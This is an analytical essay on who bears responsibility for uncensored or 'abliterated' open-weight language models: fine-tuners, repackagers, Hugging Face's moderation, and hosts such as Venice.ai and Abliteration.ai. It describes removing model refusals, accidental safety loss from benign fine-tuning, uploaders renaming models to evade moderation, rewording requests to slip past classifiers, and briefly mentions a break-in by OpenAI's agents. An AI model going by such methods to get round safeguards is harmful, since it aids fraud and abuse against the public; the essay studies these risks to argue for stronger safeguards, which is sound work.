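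Accurately describing a modified model helps people who would misuse it as well as people who need to avoid it. The word "uncensored" in a model's name helps fraudsters find it, but it also warns a company that wants a chatbot for children. Omitting this information is worse. Lin and colleagues found nothing on the page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B about whether the model had safeguards, and had to infer from its training data that it probably had none. In their tests, it successfully answered about 93% of harmful requests. A builder who chose it for its conversational skill could have deployed it publicly without knowing this. Fine-tuners should therefore describe what they removed, and use gating rather than a vague description to keep the model from people who would misuse it.

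### What a disclaimer can do

Hartford's essay ends with the disclaimer "You are responsible for whatever you do with the output of these models". Other fine-tuners write "for research only" or say they accept no responsibility for misuse.

A warning works when the person who reads it can prevent the harm and wants to. The label on a sleeping pill can keep a patient from driving, but it doesn't protect someone whose drink was spiked with the pill. Similarly, a fine-tuner who tells builders that a model answers dangerous requests and needs filters before they offer it to the public has done much of what he owes to honest builders. But his warning does nothing for a pensioner whom a fraudster deceives with the model, because the pensioner never saw it and the fraudster, who did, has no wish to prevent the harm.

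Publishers can't rely on users to obey their terms. Lin and colleagues traced a group of web applications to 98 open uncensored models and found that people used at least a quarter of those models in ways that broke their licences.

A "for research only" label means more if the publisher acts on it, for example by asking researchers to apply for access. It means very little on a page where anyone can download the model and the publisher recommends it for role-play on a phone. A disclaimer of "no responsibility for use" has even less moral effect. Two businesses can agree which of them will pay if something goes wrong, but a fraud victim is not party to that agreement. The user's responsibility doesn't cancel the publisher's, just as a driver's responsibility for a crash caused by bad brakes doesn't cancel that of the mechanic who certified them.

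A fine-tuner who publishes a model with a disclaimer deserves more blame than one who publishes without it only if he uses the disclaimer as a substitute for a precaution he would otherwise have taken. Anyone who deliberately removes refusals knows what he has removed, and a disclaimer only makes that harder to deny. If a disclaimer increased his blame by proving that he foresaw the harm, fine-tuners would have a reason to say nothing, and honest builders would lose a useful warning.

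### Losing safeguards by accident

A fine-tuner who never meant to change a model's refusals can weaken them without knowing it, at least at first. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of helpful questions and answers. Both models became more willing to follow harmful instructions, though much less so than models trained on harmful examples. The researchers suggested that a model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less cautious. They imagined someone adapting a safe model into a chatbot for high-school students without realizing that it now produces harmful content.

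Later studies found large effects from ordinary data. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained several models on 5,000 pairs of real customer support messages from a booking service. On average, the models gave clear, strong refusals to 42.6% of a set of harmful requests before the training and to less than 10% afterwards. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covered nine languages and found that compliance with harmful requests quadrupled in some settings. The result depended on the languages used for both training and testing, so a company that tests its Portuguese chatbot only in English could miss the problem.

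Other results are less alarming. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four fairly small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Only the smallest model became more harmful on average. The two largest stayed about the same, and the fourth became less harmful.

They also found a flaw in a common way of measuring harm. Some of their models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they answered harmful questions the same way. An automated judge classed many of these useless replies as unsafe. Some of the safety loss reported in other studies could therefore be a loss of coherence.

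The largest of these studies, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain the disagreement. It examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that harmless fine-tuning often changed a model's safety substantially, but the same model could improve on one test and get worse on another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found similar variety among medical models. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

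Small models trained to reason step by step may need particular care. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two such models gave unsafe answers to 54–58% of harmful requests, compared with at most 22% for the ordinary Qwen and Llama models. Because these are different models, the reasoning training may not have caused the whole gap.

### The duty to test again

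Fine-tuners can't tell without testing whether their training has weakened a model's safeguards. The original developer's tests don't settle the matter, because they were run before the model was changed. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuners are usually best placed to measure the change and repair it. They have both versions of the model, know what they trained it on, and can act before anyone else has a copy of the modified version. Testing is also a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Fine-tuners therefore have a duty to test a model again before publishing it.

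If a fine-tuner doesn't check and repair a model's safeguards before publishing it, that work falls to people who know less about the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that take a fine-tuned model from a public hub without repeating its safety training. They must decide whether to use, reject or repair it, often without a full account of how the fine-tuner trained it.

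A basic test puts the same harmful requests to the original and modified models and compares the answers. It should include harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Fine-tuners should test in the languages their users speak and read some of the answers themselves, in case an automated judge labels nonsense as harmful. They should also look at more than the number of refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o-mini that still refused most harmful requests after fine-tuning, but threatened to kill a user for voting.

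Testing a model with just 100 harmful requests would easily reveal a fall in refusals from 90% to 50%, but would be much less useful for finding rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 500, a test of 100 has about an 82% chance of missing the problem. That risk may be acceptable for a model that summarises football reports, but not for one that advises patients about their medicines.

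Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that people who modify a model may know too little about it to identify the risks they have created. Original developers should therefore publish the tests they used, where safe, so that fine-tuners can repeat them. A hobbyist could reasonably run a short version and say so on the model's page, but a company selling a medical model should do much more.

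A fine-tuner who finds a problem can often fix it. Some repairs in SafeTune take only seconds of computing if he has suitable versions of the original model to compare with his own. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes another repair for published models. If no repair works, he can warn users, restrict access to the model or keep it private. Once he knows about a serious loss of safeguards and publishes without a warning, he can no longer call that loss an accident.

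In 2022 a fine-tuner could hardly have been expected to know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Today someone who publishes a customer-service model without testing its safeguards is careless, though much less blameworthy than someone who removes the refusals on purpose. Blame should also depend on how much the model's users are likely to rely on those safeguards. Parents whose child uses a homework chatbot rely on them heavily, while a programmer who uses a model to tidy up code hardly does.

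### What repackagers owe

Repackagers don't deliberately change which requests a model refuses, and compression affects refusals only slightly, so expecting them to repeat every safety test would be excessive. But they do choose which models to convert, or choose to let other people decide.

10a Labs estimates that 80% of mradermacher's output consists of uncensored models, and the account's request system has about 3,000 discussions. Whoever runs the account can't plausibly claim not to have known what it was distributing. RichardErkhov's owner could more easily have overlooked 364 uncensored models among the account's thousands of ordinary ones. Three people run another account, tensorblock, as an automated service. Automation may explain why nobody looked at a particular model, but the people who built the system decided how much it would check.

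Any repackager could easily automate a search for the keywords that Triangle104 used to find uncensored models, and have a person review the matches. The reviewer could decline to convert a model whose page advertises it for fraud, but still convert one that its maker intended for fiction.

Repackagers should copy the original page's warnings, test results and licence, and link to the model they started from. Otherwise a careful fine-tuner's warning may be missing from the page where most home users find the model. If the fine-tuner later withdraws the model because it is dangerous, a repackager who hears about it should delete the converted copies too.

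If a repackager declines to convert a model, someone else will often do it within hours because conversion is so easy. This reduces the blame for converting one more ordinary uncensored model. The argument is weaker for the three accounts that produced about half of all the copies, since a fraudster without technical skills may depend on someone else to convert models. Repackagers could also decline models that were openly built for crime with almost no effect on legitimate users.

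## How model hubs moderate

If a repackager converts a model it should have declined, the hub can still take the copy down. Hugging Face has removed some dangerous models and left up others that look similar, partly because models are harder to judge than the posts and pictures that most websites moderate.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can decide whether to delete a threatening post by reading it, but reading a model's weights reveals almost nothing about what the model will write. Gorwa and Veale add that a model is both content and a tool.

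A model is content because people can sometimes extract its training data. GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training text. A model can also combine facts from several sources, for example into a profile of a private person that nobody had written. A hub usually can't see the training data, so it may not discover such material until many people are using the model.

A model is a tool because the harm depends on what people do with it. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a moderator could consider what the uploader intended, how people have used the model, or how they could use it. Suppose someone publishes an uncensored model for writing crime fiction, and a gang uses it to write phishing emails. A moderator who considers only intentions would keep the model. One who considers actual use would remove it if the police told her about the gang. One who considers possible use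 would have rejected it at upload, along with almost every other capable model.

Intentions are the easiest to check because uploaders often state them in a model's name or description, but they are easy to hide. Evidence of actual misuse seldom reaches a hub because most misuse happens on other people's computers. A hub would have to test a model to judge its possible uses, and testing takes much longer than reading a description.

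### From a warning label to a ban

The mildest response is a label, such as Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of a model's page. Visitors can click past the warning or turn such warnings off. The tag helps people who don't want to see violent or sexual material, but it doesn't protect people from fraud committed with the model.

A hub can also keep a model out of search results and lists of popular models, or switch off the online demo that lets visitors try it without installing anything. These measures deter people who are merely curious or have little technical skill. Gorwa and Veale consider switching off the demo a fairly limited response, because people can easily run the model elsewhere.

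Requirements for access to gated models range from ticking a box to getting individual approval. When Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2023, Hugging Face did not verify the contact details people gave when requesting access, so they could use a false name. For Llama 2, it had a stricter arrangement with Meta that admitted only people whose email addresses were on an approved list.

The hub can also remove the model or ban the account. A ban takes down everything the owner has published, so it makes most sense for people who keep uploading forbidden models.

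Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, says that when users flag a model as high risk, the company considers making it less visible, asking the owner to gate it or make it private, or disabling access. Gating the model and making it private both depend on the owner's cooperation. A fine-tuner who weakened a model's safeguards by accident may well agree, but one who removed them on purpose has little reason to, unless he expects the company to disable the model if he refuses.

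### GPT-4chan

In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, a forum notorious for far-right hatred. He had the model, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 messages on the same board. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it or try it in a browser demo. A graduate student who entered harmless tweets into the demo got a racist slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

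Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. After three days, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demo and one-click deployment. Staff later blocked access completely, explaining that they couldn't find a licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

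The block on GPT-4chan was reasonable because Kilcher had built the model to imitate hateful posts and had already tried it on people who never agreed to take part. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used GPT-4chan to build better detectors of hate speech. But researchers who needed a similar model could train one from the same published posts.

The staff blocked GPT-4chan because a gate could not ensure that people would use it only for research. That reason is too broad. No gate can ensure this for any model, so Hugging Face would have to block every uncensored model on its site. A better reason is that GPT-4chan had few legitimate uses to weigh against the likely abuse.

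The company published a content policy that August, but it set no standards for models and only invited public discussion of them. In June 2023 the company replaced that policy with a single list of forbidden content that covered both models and comments.

### Hugging Face's current policy

The current policy is dated April 2025. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, last captured it in October 2026. The policy forbids any sexual material involving minors, sexual content made without consent, fraud and deliberate deception. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* also quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company promises immediate action against clear violations.

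The company leaves other cases to its own judgement. The clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* allows it to moderate other types of content as machine learning advances, with consent as a "core value". This lets the company respond to dangers nobody anticipated. But the clause contains no criteria, notice period or procedure, so fine-tuners can't tell in advance whether their models will be removed.

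Hugging Face can disable or remove content and suspend or close accounts. Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the company by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

Anyone who wants a model removed can report it from the model's page, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The owner can then answer, and other users can see the arguments. This works badly for a woman who finds a model that makes sexual images of her, because her complaint would draw attention to the model. The company also accepts reports by email, which would suit her better.

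None of the published rules mentions uncensored models. The ban on hacking tools depends on what the maker designed the tool to do, and most people who remove refusals have no particular attack in mind. If any model that writes malware on request "attempts to generate malicious code", then many ordinary models break the rule too, since hackers easily overcome their safeguards. Uncensored models as such are therefore allowed unless Hugging Face uses its discretion against them.

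One stricter clause requires users, before uploading anything, to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The clause covers possible use, so a fine-tuner who removed every refusal from a capable model could hardly claim to have followed it. However, ConductAtlas labels it as a duty of Australian users. That limit may have a legal reason, but it has no moral one, because children elsewhere need the same protection.

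### Models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, announced a ban on models that recreate real people, after pressure from its payment processors. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users coordinated on the chat service Discord to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The users gave the copies names such as "Test model" so that searches for a celebrity would not find them, and built a separate website to direct people to the right copy.

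Hugging Face's policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and a few of these models were defensible, such as two of Vladimir Putin that could have been used for political satire. But most depicted female celebrities, and people had used Civitai mainly for pornography.

A moderator who opened a page called "Test model" would have learned nothing from it. After 404 Media's article, though, Hugging Face had a good way to find the models. It could have asked the Zurich researchers for their list of the deleted files' hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, and compared it with the hashes of its own files. This would have found exact copies even if their owners had renamed them, but it would have missed altered ones, because even a tiny change to a file gives it a different hash.

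A week later, the AI news site Transformer found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* also describes a model for making sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, which had been online for almost five months. These models clearly broke the rules. When Transformer sent Hugging Face the links, the company removed some of the models but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders. Its head of communications said the team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it.

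Waiting for reports is a reasonable excuse when nobody has pointed out a problem. Hugging Face lost that excuse once it was warned, because it knew which accounts had uploaded the models and could have checked what else they had published. It deserves much more blame for the models it left up afterward than for those it had missed before.

Some of the tools also run on Hugging Face's own machines, as online demos called Spaces. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to examine the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their outputs, and none checked users' requests or uploaded pictures.

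The researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only error messages, and recorded 1,081 different requests in a week. They classed 73% of these as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53, concerned a minor.

These figures are rough because a language model classified the requests and the researchers checked only a sample. People who got an error message may also have reworded their request and tried again, so a few users could have sent many of the 1,081. But even a much smaller share would be serious, and Hugging Face can't say it lost control when somebody downloaded the model, because it could require any Space that edits photographs of people to check requests and results.

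GitHub has a clearer rule about tools of this kind. It bans projects that promote or suggest using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, and it considers how a project is configured and marketed. This lets moderators act before anyone has made an image, but they still have to enforce the rule. In 2023, Gorwa and Veale found several copies of DeepNude, a program that digitally undresses women, still on GitHub although its policies seemed to prohibit them.

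### Models marketed for cyberattacks

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that Audnai had made and advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported the removal in November and found that Audnai still had another uncensored GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could download just by accepting some conditions. In July, more than 6,500 models on the site had labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not others.

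Hugging Face can defend treating the removed model differently from most of the 6,500, because its policy forbids models designed for attacks but not the removal of refusals. Its treatment of other models marketed for hacking is harder to defend. An account called dealignai describes its copy of GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claims that the model produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face might answer that penetration testers need such models too, but the same argument could have applied to the model it removed.

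The company may have had a good reason for the difference, such as a complaint with evidence of misuse. But without an explanation, fine-tuners can't learn the rule, and outsiders can't tell whether the company is following one.

Enforcing the policy by looking at names also encourages uploaders to rename their models. Someone whose hacking model is removed can upload it again as "unrestricted". Removing the first version is still worthwhile, because openly inviting criminals makes misuse more likely. But moderators should also consider a model's abilities, since a small, outdated model labelled as a hacking tool may be less dangerous than an uncensored copy of a leading model with a bland description.

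### What removal achieves

10a Labs argues that takedowns do little, because copies of the repackager Triangle104's models have outlasted its account. The firm does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account, and did not measure whether people downloaded fewer of those models afterwards. The case is good evidence that removal seldom eliminates a model, but it only weakly supports the claim that removal makes no difference, because a copy on an obscure site reaches fewer people than one on the main hub.

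Removing models from a hub can apparently have some effect. The 5,000 Civitai models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face were about a tenth of those Civitai had deleted, and people needed a special website to find them. The rest may have survived in places nobody has searched, so the effect could be much smaller than it appears. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the finished models to everyone.

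The timing of a removal matters. If five people a day download a model and each has a 1% chance of uploading it somewhere else, the chance that another copy exists is about 5% after one day and 95% after two months. A quick check when someone uploads a model can therefore do more to prevent copies than a careful investigation after a journalist finds it.

A hub should also look for copies on its own site. Each original has an average of 2.4 repackaged versions, so deleting only the originals would leave about 70% of the repositories in place.

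Hugging Face cannot remove copies hosted elsewhere. Ollama, the program that made Dolphin models popular, has its own online library. In 10a Labs' survey, the instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted every Dolphin model, many of those applications would probably keep working, and new users could still install them. Ollama's operators therefore also have a duty to moderate, and for home users their decisions may matter more than Hugging Face's.

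After one hub removes a malicious model, copies on other hubs can still put people at risk. In November 2026, a security researcher found five repositories on Hugging Face that hid malicious software or instructions inside model files, including two models advertised as "uncensored". Hugging Face disabled all five, but Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that a copy of one was still available from Ollama. Hubs could reduce this problem by sharing the hashes of files they remove for serious reasons.

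Some people will move to hubs that nobody moderates. Gorwa and Veale describe one called Shoggoth, which its makers designed so that no company could remove anything from it. Strict moderation on Hugging Face might send more fine-tuners there, but a fraudster with little technical skill is less likely to follow them. Removal may therefore have limited results, but that doesn't justify the largest hub continuing to supply models that clearly break its rules.

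### What a hub owes

Hugging Face's obligation to moderate comes from what it knows about the models, what it can do about them and what it gains from hosting them. It has this obligation even though it did not remove any model's refusals and rarely knows what a user intends.

Thousands of uploaders state in a model's name that they have removed its refusals, and Hugging Face can see how often people download each one. The company also receives reports of problems from users, researchers and journalists, and it can act on them quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* describes 42 fake login pages that the firm Aikido Security found on Hugging Face in October 2026. All were offline within two weeks of Aikido's warning, but 23 of them had first appeared more than a year earlier. The company seems much better at responding to reports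 than at looking for problems itself.

The usual defence is that nobody can carefully examine more than 3 million models, but computers can do some of the work. The researcher who found the five malicious repositories had scanned every public model on the site. Hugging Face's partner Protect AI already scans models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Scanning for harmful purposes is harder because bad intentions, unlike malware, have no recognisable form.

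Still, a hub would need only three or four employees to check the models that openly call themselves uncensored. 10a Labs counted at most 1,077 new ones a month in early 2026, including repackaged copies. About 30% of its search results were false alarms, so a hub would have to check roughly 1,550 pages to find them all. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 517 hours a month. The employees would miss models with misleading names and could not run thorough tests. But they could find models whose makers advertise them for crime, and pick out uncensored copies of the most capable models for closer examination.

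Profit gives Hugging Face a further reason to pay for moderation. It probably earns nothing directly from most uncensored models, and free downloads cost it money. But it sells computing power and other services to people who come because almost every open model is there. A hub can reasonably pay for moderation out of its general income, as a nightclub pays for door staff even though most guests never cause trouble. In its 2023 newsletter, the company accepted that hosts have a responsibility because they may amplify harm.

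For these reasons, Hugging Face should do more than answer complaints. It should check new uploads for obvious violations, remove models built for fraud or sexual abuse along with their copies, and ban people who keep uploading them. It should also restrict access to uncensored versions of the most dangerous models by reviewing each request, rather than just having users tick a box. For a small uncensored model that writes stories, a label is probably enough.

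A small hub has a weaker duty to search. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023 and could not have examined everything its users published. But even a tiny company can act on a clear report and choose not to add features that make abuse easier. Civitai added such a feature when it let users offer rewards for models of specific real people.

### The cost of removing too much

Hugging Face has sometimes removed models too readily. In 2023 it took down one that apparently let people make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they liked. The company justified the removal by saying that the licence for some of the software behind the model prohibited "political activities". It published the removal request with parts redacted, so Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether the complaint came from the software's makers, a government or somebody else. In many countries the model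 would have counted as legitimate satire. Enforcing every licence term would let developers, and anyone able to pressure them, decide what people may publish.

Automated moderation can wrongly flag acceptable models on a large scale. Suppose 10,000 of 3 million models deserve removal. A program that finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others would also flag almost 30,000 acceptable models, so about three quarters of its flags would be mistakes. A hub can use such a program to choose which models its staff review, but not to delete models automatically.

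A ban on all models with their refusals removed would also be too broad. It could cover Perplexity's R1 1776, which answers questions that the Chinese government would prefer to suppress, and models that researchers need for testing filters. Account bans can be too broad as well. Banning the repackager RichardErkhov would remove 364 uncensored models along with more than 25,000 ordinary ones.

Security teams have a particularly good claim to adaptable models. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it tried several models before turning to an open one that it could adapt for security research, as co-founder Thomas Wolf later said. His account supports keeping such models available to defenders, but it doesn't show that they have to be available to everyone.

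Experts disagree about how to balance these interests. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate security weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards do not justify the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, wants people to study ways of customising models without removing almost all their restrictions.

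A hub could require gated access for security models, as a careful fine-tuner would anyway, and let smaller teams apply with a reference from a client or university. Some approved users might leak a model, and some honest applicants would have to wait, but most defenders could still use the models.

### What Nvidia's purchase would change

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report republished by NDTV.

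Huang said in his announcement that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he gave no budget or staff numbers. Nvidia could easily afford to hire moderators. A hundred of them at $150,000 each would cost $15 million a year, a little over 0.1% of the purchase price. Nvidia also has the computers to test popular uncensored models instead of relying on their descriptions. If the deal goes through, the hub will find it very hard to argue that it lacks the resources to moderate.

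Nvidia may still be unwilling to moderate, because it sells more chips when more people run models, including uncensored ones. Huang has also promised to support open models from "every model builder". But more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and many of them would not want to share a platform with tools for sexual abuse. Payment processors persuaded Civitai to change its rules, and large customers could put similar pressure on Nvidia.

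The purchase would also make wrongful removals more worrying. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia publishes its own models, so it could benefit from removing a competitor's model or making it harder to find, and could call either a safety measure. Huang says the platform will stay open to everyone. Fine-tuners and rival developers would have better reason to believe him if Hugging Face published its reasons for each removal and let an independent body overturn its decisions.

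## Companies that run modified models for customers

A hub hands over a copy of a model, whereas a hosting provider runs the model itself, handles every request and is paid for the use. The provider therefore takes a direct part in what customers do with the model.

A host has a lot of control because it can decide whether to serve each request. If it learns that a customer is running a scam, it can stop serving them the next day.

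A host can also know more about how a model is used, since it receives customers' requests and can ask what they are for. But a host that handles a million requests a day won't know what is in them unless it checks. Large companies do check. Google, for example, uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse of its AI products, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Some hosts of uncensored models have chosen to know much less about what their customers request.

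### Venice.ai

Venice.ai markets itself as a private alternative to the big AI companies. It offers 144 models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, so uncensored models are only part of its business. But it commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of the Dolphin family of models. According to the creator's account in FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, the project aimed to make the "most uncensored version" of a model from the French company Mistral. The resulting model became the default for all Venice users.

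The fine-tuner presents Dolphin as a solution for businesses whose AI suppliers change or withdraw models without warning, which can break software built on them. That is a good reason to use an open-weight model, but it doesn't explain why the model should have no refusals, because Mistral's original would have been just as stable.

OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* advertises the model as having a refusal rate of 2.2%, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. Those two models refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests, so the test must have consisted mostly of sensitive ones.

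Venice had few other limits when Dataconomy (2024) described the service. Paying customers could switch off a setting called "Safe Venice". People could send a limited number of requests a day without an account, or sign up with an anonymous email address. The company saw only their IP address, which identifies an internet connection and is easy to disguise. Wombatech's *Welcome to Venice*, a copy of the company's own introduction, also says "No accounts required".

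Venice bears more responsibility than a host that picks a ready-made model, because it asked for the refusals to be removed. People can also download the model, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. The firm also found 77 projects on GitHub that use either the model or Venice's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Venice can cut off projects that use its service, but not those that run a downloaded copy.

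### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, runs its modified models itself and doesn't offer the weights for download, according to Fame Systems, a German technology site. If one of its models turned out to be unusually dangerous, the company could withdraw it from every customer at once.

In August 2026, Abliteration.ai launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its customers as security testers, trust and safety teams, AI researchers, makers of training data, and defence and government contractors. Its co-founder, Devon, says the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

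Some of the demand for modified models is genuine. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* notes that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 complained when it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. SC Media reports that some security firms value uncensored models for advanced testing, but others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. The service is probably useful but not essential to defenders.

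The company also seems to want a wider audience. The keywords its home page supplies to search engines include "no filter ai" and "claude refused prompt alternative". This is a little like Grokster's attempt to attract former Napster users, but it is weaker evidence of bad intent, because someone whose request Claude has refused may be a security tester, a novelist or a fraudster.

Abliteration.ai would lose little revenue by turning fraudsters away. It charges about $5 per million tokens, according to its page for security teams, *Developer-Controlled Security AI*. If a phishing email takes 300 tokens, the company would earn about $150 from 100,000 of them, so it can't claim that refusing the sender is a great sacrifice.

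A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that they can't produce images or video. They refuse little else. In a test the company cites, its model refused only 3 of 100 harmful requests. The exceptions show that the company can choose what its models refuse. If it can block descriptions of self-harm, it could also try to block instructions for making nerve agents, which hardly any of its customers need.

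The company's rules require customers who test security to have written permission from the owner of every system they target. The company says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts. But SC Media reports that the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks, although it is working on preventing violence. A permission rule would stop few attackers if the company never asked for proof.

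The company's main answer is Policy Gateway, a filter that customers buy separately and set up themselves. It can allow a request, refuse it, rewrite it, remove private details or pass it to a person. A bank could use it to stop employees from asking for help with harassing a colleague. Policy Gateway protects customers from misuse by their own users, but it doesn't protect the public from customers who intend harm, such as fraudsters, because they have no reason to buy a filter that would block their own requests.

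In September 2026, the co-founder told TechCrunch that the company was still deciding where responsibility should fall. The answer was candid and the question is hard, but the company was already selling access. A company still has to check that a model is safe before selling access to it, even if it hasn't decided who should be responsible for checking.

### Keeping no records of prompts

According to Abliteration.ai's *Zero Retention* (2026), the company stores the number of tokens in each request, the time, error codes and billing details. It processes requests and answers in memory and never writes them to disk. Venice makes much the same promise in *Privacy*.

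Venice defends this policy by arguing that companies share the data they collect with outsiders, from advertising networks to governments, and that even a company with good intentions can suffer a breach. It concludes that the only way to give users reasonable privacy is not to collect the data. This argument is strong, especially for security work. A tester's requests may describe unfixed weaknesses in a client's network, so a thief who stole a year of those requests would have a list of companies to break into.

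Critics can reply that this ignorance is convenient, because a host that never learns what its customers are doing can't be accused of having known. Suppose a stranger offers a man £5,000 to carry a locked suitcase across a border, and the man deliberately doesn't ask what is inside. If it contains drugs, his ignorance hardly excuses him. But a postman doesn't know what is in the letters he delivers either, and nobody blames him for not knowing.

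The two cases differ in more than motive. The man with the suitcase has a strong reason to suspect a crime, he could easily ask, and he could refuse the job. The postman has no reason to suspect any particular letter, and opening them all would violate the privacy of thousands of people. A person is blameworthy for not looking when he has good reason to suspect serious harm, could reasonably check, and could act on what he found. He is more blameworthy if he avoids looking so that he can later deny knowing, but someone who sincerely believes in privacy can still be careless.

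A company that offers uncensored models to strangers has more reason than an ordinary host to suspect misuse, because its service attracts people whom other services have turned away. It can also act on what it finds. Whether it should check depends on how much privacy its customers would lose.

Privacy is a good reason for a host not to store prompts, but the host can still check them. A program could examine each request in memory, block the dangerous ones and delete the rest. Abliteration.ai can't easily call this impractical, because its Policy Gateway already applies customers' rules within milliseconds without storing the text. According to Raptor Group's *Venice is now verifiably private with NEAR AI*, the chip that processes a request in Venice's standard mode has access to the plain text, so Venice could run a similar check in that mode.

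Checking requests is harder when a host has made itself unable to read them. In March 2026 Venice introduced a mode that keeps requests encrypted as they pass through its servers. According to AI Productivity, only a sealed area of a partner's hardware can decrypt them. DuckDuckGo, a search company, offers a similar arrangement for gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, but those models retain the refusal behavior their developers built in, so they can still refuse a request for help with a bomb even though no company can see it.

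A host that offered the same secrecy with an uncensored model would remove both the model's refusals and the host's own checks on requests. It could restore the checks by running its checking program inside the sealed area, where the program could block a request without revealing it to anyone. A host that knows about this option and rejects it can't use encryption as an excuse for not knowing what its customers request.

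### Screening requests and verifying customers

One proposal is for hosts to run classifiers that block dangerous requests, at least those involving cyberattacks or biological weapons. Another is for them to find out who their customers are. Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) argues that hosts are well placed to carry out "proportionate due diligence" on customers who use uncensored models on a large scale.

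Blocking requests and closing accounts work much better together. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of dangerous requests and a customer keeps rewording his. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, he has about a 96% chance of getting at least one answer in 30 attempts. If the host closes his account after three blocked requests, that chance falls to about 27%. But closing the account achieves little if he can open another with a new email address, so the host also needs some way to recognise him.

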